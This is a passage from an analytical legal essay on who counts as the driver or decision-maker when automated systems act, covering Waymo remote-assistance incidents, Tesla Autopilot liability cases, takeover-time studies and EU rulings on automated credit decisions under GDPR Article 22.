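4. So the worker is driving for that moment, and owes other road users a driver's duty of care.

Koopman's inability to find an obvious dividing line in this gradual series doesn't show that scenarios 1 and 7 are alike. Nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, but some men are bald and others are not. There is also a real change at 6a, because the worker stops watching the road. In scenarios 4 and 5 the worker has to notice dangers that the software has missed, while in 6a they only have to answer correctly when it displays a question. But Koopman holds the worker in 6a responsible only for the answer, which seems about right, and the step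 from 6b to 7 is as weak as he says, because a company can't change what its staff do by editing its website.

The first premise is open to doubt because pressing "go" can be either a command or a piece of information. If a driver who can't see the lights asks a passenger what colour they are, and the passenger wrongly says green, we would not normally call the passenger the driver, though we might well blame them. Koopman argues both that the worker is a driver and that the worker should take care, but the second could be true without the first.

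### One input among many

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, answered questions about the company's remote workers at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* quotes Waymo as saying that its vehicle "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task" and that what the remote worker provides "is just one additional input". Waymo was more explicit in its letter to Markey two weeks later, writing that it does "not utilize remote drivers" and that its software handles all real-time driving and can reject an agent's suggestions.

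This amounts to denying Koopman's second premise. If the software weighs the remote agent's answer against everything else it detects and can reject it, the software decides whether the car goes. Miller, who defends remote assistance, compares the agents to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them. He also points out that nobody thinks a dispatcher is driving the taxi when its driver radios for help.

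Those comparisons are imperfect because a pilot or a taxi driver can be held responsible for following bad guidance, even if the adviser is not. When an agent advises software, there may be no other human whose conduct a court could examine.

Koopman answers the "one additional input" argument by pointing out that an accelerator pedal has been one computer input among many for decades. We can't tell from the number of inputs which one made the difference. The computer's power to refuse a human's input doesn't settle who is driving either. Many ordinary cars override the driver's foot and brake automatically when they are about to hit something, and the person at the wheel is still the driver.

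It matters how often an agent's answer decides what a car does and how often the software overrules it. Waymo presumably knows, but it declined to give Markey such figures, calling them trade secrets. All seven companies refused to say how often their workers intervene, so the remaining evidence comes from incidents.

### A red light and a school bus

In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped at a red light, then set off before the light changed. As the car entered the junction, its software detected a moped coming from the side and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. Waymo attributed the mistake to an incorrect command from a remote operator, according to a Forbes article that Koopman quotes.

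Waymo also had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6981* (2024) reproduces an account that closely matches the incident. In it, Waymo mentions the red light, the moped and the wet road but not a remote worker, and the entry for driver or operator type is "None". Waymo reported no injuries, but if the rider had been badly hurt and relied on this account, they would have had no reason to suspect a person had made a mistake.

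The second incident is better documented, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has video of it. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic to wait. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally during the same stop, so the agent's mistake was not unusual.

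Markey's staff asked whether the agent had lacked a US driving licence or had seen an out-of-date picture, but neither seems likely. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold foreign licences, but this one was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the agent's answer, since the stop arms were still out when the car passed. The agent may have misread the scene. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

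The agent's answer probably caused the car to move, in the sense that the car would have stayed where it was if the agent had said "Yes". It had already stopped, and the question would have been pointless if the software was going to drive on regardless. This isn't certain, because Waymo's cars had also been passing school buses for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that an update had led the software to treat its own stopped car as blocking the bus and to move out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, about two months before the Austin incident.

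The correction may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the correction in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Some of those later violations may involve wrong answers from agents and others only software, but they would look the same to a child at the bus stop.

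A more interesting question is whether the software could have refused the agent's answer. Waymo cites a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because it has detected a cyclist about to cross that path. In San Francisco, the car set off on the agent's instruction but braked for the moped. Both examples involve a possible collision, which the sensors can detect regardless of what the agent says.

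The software sends a remote agent a question because it lacks a reliable answer, so it may have little to check a wrong reply against. Markey's staff thought the Austin incident cast doubt on the industry's claim that its software would ignore dangerous advice. I would draw the narrower conclusion that the software can probably reject a suggestion that conflicts with what it detects, but is a poor safeguard against a false statement about something it could not determine.

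Companies could make the software more reluctant to act on an agent's answer, but the cars would then get stuck more often. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in junctions and blocked traffic. According to a Waymo statement quoted in Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the cars got through more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals but sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up. Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, speculated that the cars might also have been rejecting everything the agents recommended.

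### What the job title changes

Koopman worries mainly about compensation for victims. He argues that negligence applies to people, not products, so if no person was driving, a victim has to bring a product liability claim, which is expensive and hard to win. Companies therefore have a reason to say that their remote workers do not drive.

The worry is reasonable but somewhat overstated. A company can itself be negligent, for example by training its agents badly, and a careless person can be liable without being a driver. American courts have often considered cases in which a motorist waves another driver across a road when it isn't safe. They disagree about when the motorist who waved is liable, but courts that impose liability do not need to find that this motorist was driving the other car. A remote agent who tells a car that a red light is green has done something similar, and has better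 reason to expect the car to act on that information.

Waymo trains its agents on local road rules, and an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they have retrained. These procedures would make it awkward for the company to argue that agents' answers have nothing to do with safety, though they don't prove that agents owe a legal duty to other road users.

If an agent was negligent, the victim would still want a company to pay. Whether the company employed the agent would then matter, as employment did for the priest in *Bird v DP*. Waymo told Markey that it oversees its agents abroad through "vendor partners", so an agent in the Philippines may work for a contractor. Waymo might then escape vicarious liability for that agent while remaining liable for an employee in Michigan who gave the same wrong answer, even if both were called assistants.

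The job title matters more where a rule applies only to a "driver" or "operator", as many traffic offences and licensing rules do. Engineering definitions may influence how a court reads those words, but SAE did not write its standard to settle legal responsibility. The engineering classification is also open to argument. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4 on SAE's scale, meaning they need no human to take over. Koopman suggests that a car might drop to Level 2, where a human supervises the driving, for a few tens of seconds when it requests help. This doesn't fit well, since an agent answering one question is not supervising the rest of the drive. Smith suggests Level 3 for a car that just pauses in live traffic until help arrives, because it would then depend on a human in a way that Level 4 does not allow.

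### Who counts as the driver of an empty car

Legislatures can avoid much of this argument by naming a driver. Oklahoma names the automated driving system as the driver. Koopman calls this laughable because a computer cannot be accountable for anything. Oklahoma's rule stops a defendant from arguing that an empty car breaks the law merely by having no driver, but it doesn't identify anyone who could pay a fine.

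Texas took a more practical approach in 2017, making the owner of the automated driving system the operator solely for the purpose of judging compliance with traffic law. Under that rule, Waymo is the operator of its cars in Austin, so the school bus violation is Waymo's whether the software or an agent misjudged the bus. Gallun, who describes Texas as treating the system itself as the operator, thinks that driver-based liability disappears in such states and that claims against products and businesses replace it. The word "solely" casts some doubt on this, because a rule about traffic violations need not decide who was negligent.

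Alabama takes the opposite approach for commercial vehicles. According to Gallun, a person who remotely operates one is its operator under traffic and criminal law, as if they were in the cab. That clearly covers someone who drives remotely with a wheel and pedals. It is less clear whether someone who types "No" in reply to a question is remotely operating the vehicle, so Koopman's dispute would become one about what the statute means.

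Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Officers do not have to work out whether a remote worker contributed. The notice puts the violation on record with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the company's permit, so a pattern of violations could matter more than any single one.

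Most states say little about remote workers. In the table of state rules in *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), by the insurer-funded American road-safety institute IIHS, only the District of Columbia's entry mentions a "remote operator". Insurance requirements also vary widely. California requires at least $5 million in cover, while Texas requires only what it does for ordinary cars. For someone with serious injuries, that difference could matter more than who counts as the driver. There are no federal standards for remote assistance, although the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would introduce a bill on agents' location and qualifications, network delay and reporting.

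Germany regulates remote assistance and remote driving separately. Under a 2021 law, a driverless vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. The supervisor is not the driver, and the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. Waymo describes a similar power of refusal as a feature of its design. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025, and under it the person at the remote controls is the driver.

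German law also makes the dispute less important to victims. The keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is generally liable for injuries that its operation causes, even if nobody was at fault. An injured moped rider could therefore claim damages from the robotaxi company without establishing whether an agent was driving, assisting or doing neither.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if equipment, not an individual, is controlling its motion and no individual is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. The remote supervisor in Koopman's scenario 4 would fail the monitoring condition, so that shuttle would not be autonomous. The call-centre worker in scenario 6a is harder to classify, because they watch only when the software sends a question, and Koopman and Waymo disagree about whether the worker controls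 the vehicle's motion. For journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, the Act provides for a licensed operator with its own duties, so there should at least be an organisation to hold responsible.

The Act does not deal fully with remote driving. In separate advice in 2023, the Law Commission recommended requiring companies to have a licence for it when the driver is out of sight of the vehicle and nobody inside can take over. It also recommended banning remote driving from abroad, where British police would struggle to enforce the law. Remote drivers would be responsible for bad driving like any other driver, but not for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection. This seems fair, since they rely on a mobile network to operate the brakes.

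### A robot in the kitchen

Household robots raise the same question without a traffic code to help answer it. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. 1X said NEO would do some chores by itself. For chores it had not learned, the owner could schedule a session in which a 1X worker would guide it remotely, seeing through its cameras.

Suppose NEO breaks a vase during one of these sessions because the worker swings its arm carelessly. Software keeps the robot upright and turns the worker's movements into joint movements, but the worker chooses where the hand goes and when. The worker is much closer to Koopman's driver with a video feed than to an agent answering a question. The swing is the worker's act, and if the worker is an employee doing their job, 1X would ordinarily be liable for it too. The owner asked for the shelf to be dusted but had no direction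 or control of the arm, so on the reasoning in *Soblusky* and *Scott* the movement would not be the owner's.

If the same robot breaks the vase while dusting by itself, no person has moved the arm, and the owner is in the same position as someone whose parked car is hit by a driverless van. If a worker had only told the software that the shelf was empty, the case would resemble the one in Austin, because the worker would have answered carelessly without controlling the robot. The owner could not tell these cases apart by looking at the broken vase, and would need 1X's record of who or what was moving the arm.

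## Who is in charge during a handoff: autopilots and takeover requests

People who help robotaxis and household robots usually do so remotely. In most partly automated cars, the person sits in the driver's seat, and control can pass between them and the software several times in one journey. If the car hits someone, a court has to decide what the person in that seat should have been doing at that moment. Courts first faced this question in cases involving aircraft.

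On 18 July 1947, a US Army "Black Widow" fighter was crossing Ohio on autopilot at 220 mph when it hit a small Aeronca Cub, killing the Cub's pilot and his passenger. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds. He never saw the Cub, and he did not know he had hit it until he returned to base. Judge Freed held in *Brouse v. United States* (1949) that "those in charge of a plane under robot control" still have a duty to keep a proper and constant lookout. The government had to pay a total of $19,882.50.

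The fighter covered more than nine-tenths of a mile between the pilot's looks, so even by his own account his lookout was hardly constant. It made no difference that the autopilot was flying, because a 1947 autopilot could hold a course but could not see another aircraft. Nobody in the fighter was watching for other aircraft when the pilot wasn't looking. *Brouse* is weak authority on its own, since it is a short ruling by one trial judge and the fighter had also broken air safety rules. But its reasoning is hard to fault for a machine that cannot see. Modern cars can detect much of what is in front of them, which makes it tempting for drivers to stop looking.

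At Level 2 of SAE's automation scale, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct any mistakes. At Level 3, the software does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person may stop watching until the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. The rule in *Brouse* fits Level 2 almost exactly. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and the leading case about it, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerns a driver who stopped watching the road.

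### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane road with almost no lighting. He had switched on Autopilot, which combined cruise control with automatic steering. The cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, so McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph while the car continued to steer. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

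The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, gives the fullest account of the evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee of them or brake. About 1.65 seconds before the collision, Autopilot switched itself off for no recorded reason and displayed a visual alert, which a driver looking at the floor was unlikely to see. The car was then about 46 metres from the Tahoe, travelling at 62 mph (about 28 metres a second).

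McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he later accepted that an attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at that speed. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that he was responsible for stopping at signs, but he also thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. These beliefs are consistent, and a driver who held both might feel fairly safe briefly looking away from a familiar road.

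Tesla also had evidence that McGee misused Autopilot. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which the car imposed for inattentive driving. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and carry on with Autopilot. On his last journey, he had received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

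### The case against the car and the case against the driver

McGee settled with Benavides's estate and Angulo, who went to trial against Tesla alone. They claimed that the car's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the design claim was that the car lacked geofencing to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

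The geofencing argument drew on Tesla's manual, in which the company told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads. But Tesla let drivers turn it on along roads like Card Sound Road. On driver attention, the plaintiffs could cite NHTSA's conclusion that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, while the system's ease of use encouraged them to trust it. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla had gone further in a commercial, announcing that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

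Some of this evidence was weaker than it sounds. Nothing showed that McGee had seen the commercial. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, had no empirical data showing that the name confused drivers. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, though 7% of a large fleet would still be many drivers.

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and that no car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" Tesla said the Model S had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which gathers data for future features and cannot brake or steer. It added that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms and perhaps more crashes.

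Tesla's best argument is probably that McGee was pressing the accelerator, but this doesn't show that he had taken over the driving completely. Both sides agreed that he had pressed the pedal no more than 20% and that Autopilot stays on at that level. They disagreed about whether pressing it had disabled speed control and emergency braking. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that in a later Texas crash, the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, found that a driver who pressed the pedal all the way down "overrode" Autopilot. McGee had overridden the cruise control's speed limit but left the automatic steering on, so he and the car were each doing part of the driving.

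Tesla also argued that nobody had identified a comparable 2019 car with all three of the missing features. General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with two of them since 2017. Its hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's face. The braking claim is harder to support. Tesla's expert ran night-time tests with a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo, and Tesla said that none of the leading 2019 cars could have avoided the crash. The court admitted the night-time tests but excluded daylight ones at 25 mph because they were too unlike the accident.

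### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. It valued the harm to Benavides's parents at $59 million (Hanson Bridgett, 2025) and the harm to Angulo at $70 million. Tesla had to pay 33% of each amount, plus all of the punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
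|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59m | $19.47m | $39.53m |
| Angulo | $70m | $23.10m | $46.90m |
| All compensatory damages | $129m | $42.57m | $86.43m |
| Punitive damages | $200m | $200m | None |

Tesla's total was therefore $242.57 million, which news reports usually round to $243 million. The plaintiffs could not collect McGee's $86.43 million from Tesla. Any money they received from him came from the earlier settlement.

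McGee's responsibility did not remove Tesla's because the law allows one injury to have several causes. A manufacturer is not liable if the driver was the sole legal cause, but it can be liable even if he was the main one. Florida's test for a defective design also asks how safely a product performs when people use it as intended "or in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Drivers foreseeably stop paying attention, especially when a car steers itself, and two of the missing features were meant for inattentive drivers. It would be odd if a driver's inattention automatically defeated a claim that the car did too little about inattention.

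The plaintiffs still had to show that a better design would have made a difference, and their case was weaker on this point. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Cummings had a better argument about the strikeouts. She thought the changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from using Autopilot that day. A jury could reasonably find this persuasive, although Tesla would object that it judges a 2019 car by later standards.

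Design liability therefore depended on a defect that helped cause the injury. McGee's conduct did not change the car's design, but it reduced Tesla's share of the compensation by two-thirds. It could have mattered even more if he had been the one suing. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which, according to Marquette Law School, the driver had been drinking.

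### The appeal

In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. The CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla* reports that she thought McGee might have had trouble reading the manual on the car's screen, and that its passages on Autopilot were closer to instructions than to warnings. Tesla responds to the first point by arguing that McGee never read the manual, so better wording could not have stopped him.

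The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists it as pending. Tesla argues that the car wasn't defective, that McGee alone caused the crash, and that evidence about other accidents, Elon Musk's statements and Tesla's handling of the crash data unfairly turned the jury against it. The objection to the crash-data evidence is awkward for Tesla because Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations over data it had told the plaintiffs did not exist, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* recounts.

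Tesla's supporters are mainly worried about innovation. The Chamber and three other business groups argue that if a company can lose hundreds of millions of dollars for adding one safety feature but not several more, it may prefer to add none. This concern is serious, but it applies much more to the braking claim than to the other two. A manufacturer can avoid liability for letting drivers use a feature on the wrong roads by restricting where the feature works, without abandoning it.

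The punitive damages look more vulnerable. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, finding evidence that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Federal courts applying Florida law generally have to follow such decisions when the facts are close enough. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm, also argues that punitive damages are inappropriate when someone else bears most of the blame. That argument seems weaker, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and McGee's recklessness doesn't make Tesla's conduct better.

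Even if some punitive damages survive, McGee's share could reduce them. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it is $387 million and would not reduce the award. Using only Tesla's share of $42.57 million would lower the cap to $127.71 million and cut the award by more than $72 million. Tesla favours this second reading, as do the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of its own share.

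### Prosecuting the person in the seat

A criminal court has to decide whether the accused committed the offence, and it can't divide guilt into percentages the way a civil jury can divide responsibility. Another party's contribution is a defence only if it undermines one of the offence's elements.

Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in Gardena, California, on 29 December 2019 when his Tesla left a freeway, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Honda. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, in what was probably the first American felony case against a driver using a widely sold Level 2 system. At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that Riad had a hand on the wheel but that nobody braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest,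 and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

This was a fairly simple application of the rule in *Brouse*. Autopilot did not relieve Riad of the duty to watch for traffic lights, and a hand on the wheel did not show that he was watching.

The Arizona case is harder. On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel of an Uber test car in Tempe when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber was developing a car that would need no driver, but during testing Vasquez's job was to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

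The car also performed poorly. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to delay any braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit her, when it was about three and a half metres away. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and had stopped putting a second employee in the car. The NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little about operators' tendency to become complacent.

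In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. She had control in the sense that mattered to the charge, because she could have looked up and braked, and it was her job to do so. Some still see her as a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system over which she had little control. It is more troubling that nobody was prosecuted for the decisions by Uber that made her attention so important.

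### When the law lets the driver look away

A Level 3 system would not make sense under *Brouse*, because its main attraction is that the person can do something else while it drives. Legislatures have therefore changed that person's duty.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the legal role of "user-in-charge" for someone who is in a position to drive an approved vehicle but is not controlling it while the automated feature is on. With a few exceptions, that person does not commit an offence because of how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle runs a red light, the regulator can take action against the company behind the system. The user is still responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness.

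The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The demand gives the user a set period to resume control, and the user's immunity lasts until that period ends or they start driving, whichever comes first. Someone who ignores the demand can therefore become criminally responsible for driving they are not doing. An approved vehicle must be able to cope safely with a user who does not respond. In 2025 the government said it expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

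An injured person can find someone to sue without knowing whether the crash happened before or after the deadline. Under a separate UK statute from 2018, the insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If the user was driving, the victim can claim against the user in the ordinary way, and the motor insurer will normally pay.

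German law still treats the person as the driver but relaxes the driver's duties. Under section 1a of the Road Traffic Act, anyone who activates and uses a highly automated system is still driving, even with their hands off the wheel. Section 1b lets them turn their attention away from the traffic if they stay alert enough to resume control. They must resume control without delay when the system requests it, or when they should recognize from obvious circumstances that the system can no longer be used as intended.

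The second of those duties is the main difference from the British approach. Suppose heavy snow begins to cover the road and the car fails to issue a takeover request. A German driver who should have noticed the snow must take over anyway. A British user-in-charge would normally keep their immunity because the car issued no request. The German rule may prevent more accidents, but it makes what the driver may safely ignore less clear. Someone absorbed in a film could plausibly miss the snow, and a court would have to decide whether they were entitled to pay so little attention to the road.

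German law also requires these cars to record the time and place of each change of control and each takeover request. Such a record would prevent many simpler disputes, though it would not have settled what Autopilot could still do while McGee pressed the accelerator.

### How long it takes to start driving again

These statutes work well only if people can take over in the time they get. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 62 mph, a car covers roughly 75 metres in that time. People took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that kept their eyes off the road, and took over faster in urgent situations.

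That average may be too low for ordinary journeys, because participants in many experiments face an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. At 62 mph, a car travels roughly 125 metres in the first time and 170 metres in the second. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds, or about 710 metres of travel at that speed.

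A driver can also put a hand on the wheel without understanding the traffic. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) found that people took over better when they had more time and worse when they had been busy with another task.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, generally gives drivers at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. At 62 mph, the car travels about 280 metres in that time. Ten seconds would be enough for most of the drivers in these studies but not for the slowest, so it is very important that the car can also stop safely without them. If a British car used the same period, a user who had not yet taken over would lose their immunity after ten seconds, although a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence such as careless driving.

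McGee had 1.65 seconds between Autopilot switching itself off and the collision, less than the average takeover time even for people responding to an emergency. This did not legally excuse him, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching already and should not need a takeover request. Drivers may not be able to do this reliably. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a very reliable system on a test track, then put an obstacle in the road that the car would not avoid. Despite instructions about the system's limits, 21 of them crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

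## Who decided: AI drafts that a person signs

In the experiment by Victor and colleagues, some drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it. People who review paperwork can fail similarly, by reading a draft software has produced and signing it without considering whether it is right. Software now scores loan applicants, flags workers for dismissal and fills in the text of official letters. When an employee approves the result, the organisation usually maintains that the employee made the decision.

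Whether the employee really did so matters for two reasons. Some laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by showing that a person decided. Other laws give a power to a particular official, and the power has no legal effect until that official decides to use it. An Australian taxpayer learned this when the tax office disowned a letter that one of its officers had sent him.

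### The word "solely"

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

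The word "solely" matters because a lender needs one of those justifications if its software refuses loans by itself, but not if an employee makes the refusals. If any human involvement were enough, the lender could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "confirm". Courts therefore have to decide how much the person must contribute and, less obviously, at what point in the process the decision occurs.

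### A credit score as a decision

The leading case on when the decision occurs is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Lawyers usually call it *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a consumer will, for example, repay a loan by comparing the consumer with people who have similar characteristics. It sells this score to banks and other businesses.

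A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

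This was a natural defence because SCHUFA could not grant or refuse a loan. Its score looked more like evidence for somebody else's decision, just as a former landlord's reference is evidence for a new landlord.

The court rejected the defence by working through the wording of Article 22, which applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone's ability to pay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effects, the court relied on a finding by the referring German court that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. Since the score played "a determining role", producing it was itself a decision about OQ.

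The judges also worried about a gap in the law that would leave OQ with a right to an explanation but nobody both able and obliged to give it. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have made an automated one and so would not have to explain its scoring. The bank would generally be unable to explain the scoring, because SCHUFA had not told it how the scoring worked.

*SCHUFA* makes it much less useful to argue that a human decided. Suppose a bank's loan officer reads every file and signs every refusal. The refusals may well be the officer's decisions, but the officer only gets involved after the credit agency has calculated the score. If the bank nearly always refuses applicants with low scores, that calculation is still an automated decision, and the agency has to justify it under Article 22.

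Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that follows it, but only information when the bank treats it as one consideration among several. It is a little odd for an agency's legal duties to depend on how its customers use its product, especially if the agency can't observe this.

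Refusals in "almost all cases" also do not show whether a bank's staff reviewed the applications or followed the scores blindly. If the scores are accurate, staff who check each application carefully will refuse almost everyone with a low score, just as staff who never checked would. This did not matter to the court, because it was asking how much the score affected the applicant and not how hard the bank's staff had thought. *SCHUFA* therefore does not provide a test of whether a particular reviewer's involvement was genuine.

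The ruling did not ban credit scoring. It left the German court to decide whether a German statute authorised SCHUFA's scores. That court doubted that it did, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

The same reasoning could matter well beyond credit. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists Article 22 among the rules that apply to AI agents that screen CVs and rank job applicants. Suppose an agent ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top ten. The recruiter considers those ten carefully and makes a real choice among them, but nobody has read the other 390 applications, which were rejected on the ranking alone. If the employer cited the interviews as proof of human involvement, that would not address the decision most applicants would want to challenge, which is the one that denied them an interview.

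### A ten-euro phone contract

Fifteen months after its *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) what people can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was good.

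An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert thought she should also receive a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. It found that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough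 to say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company could tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets can't settle the question itself, but must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

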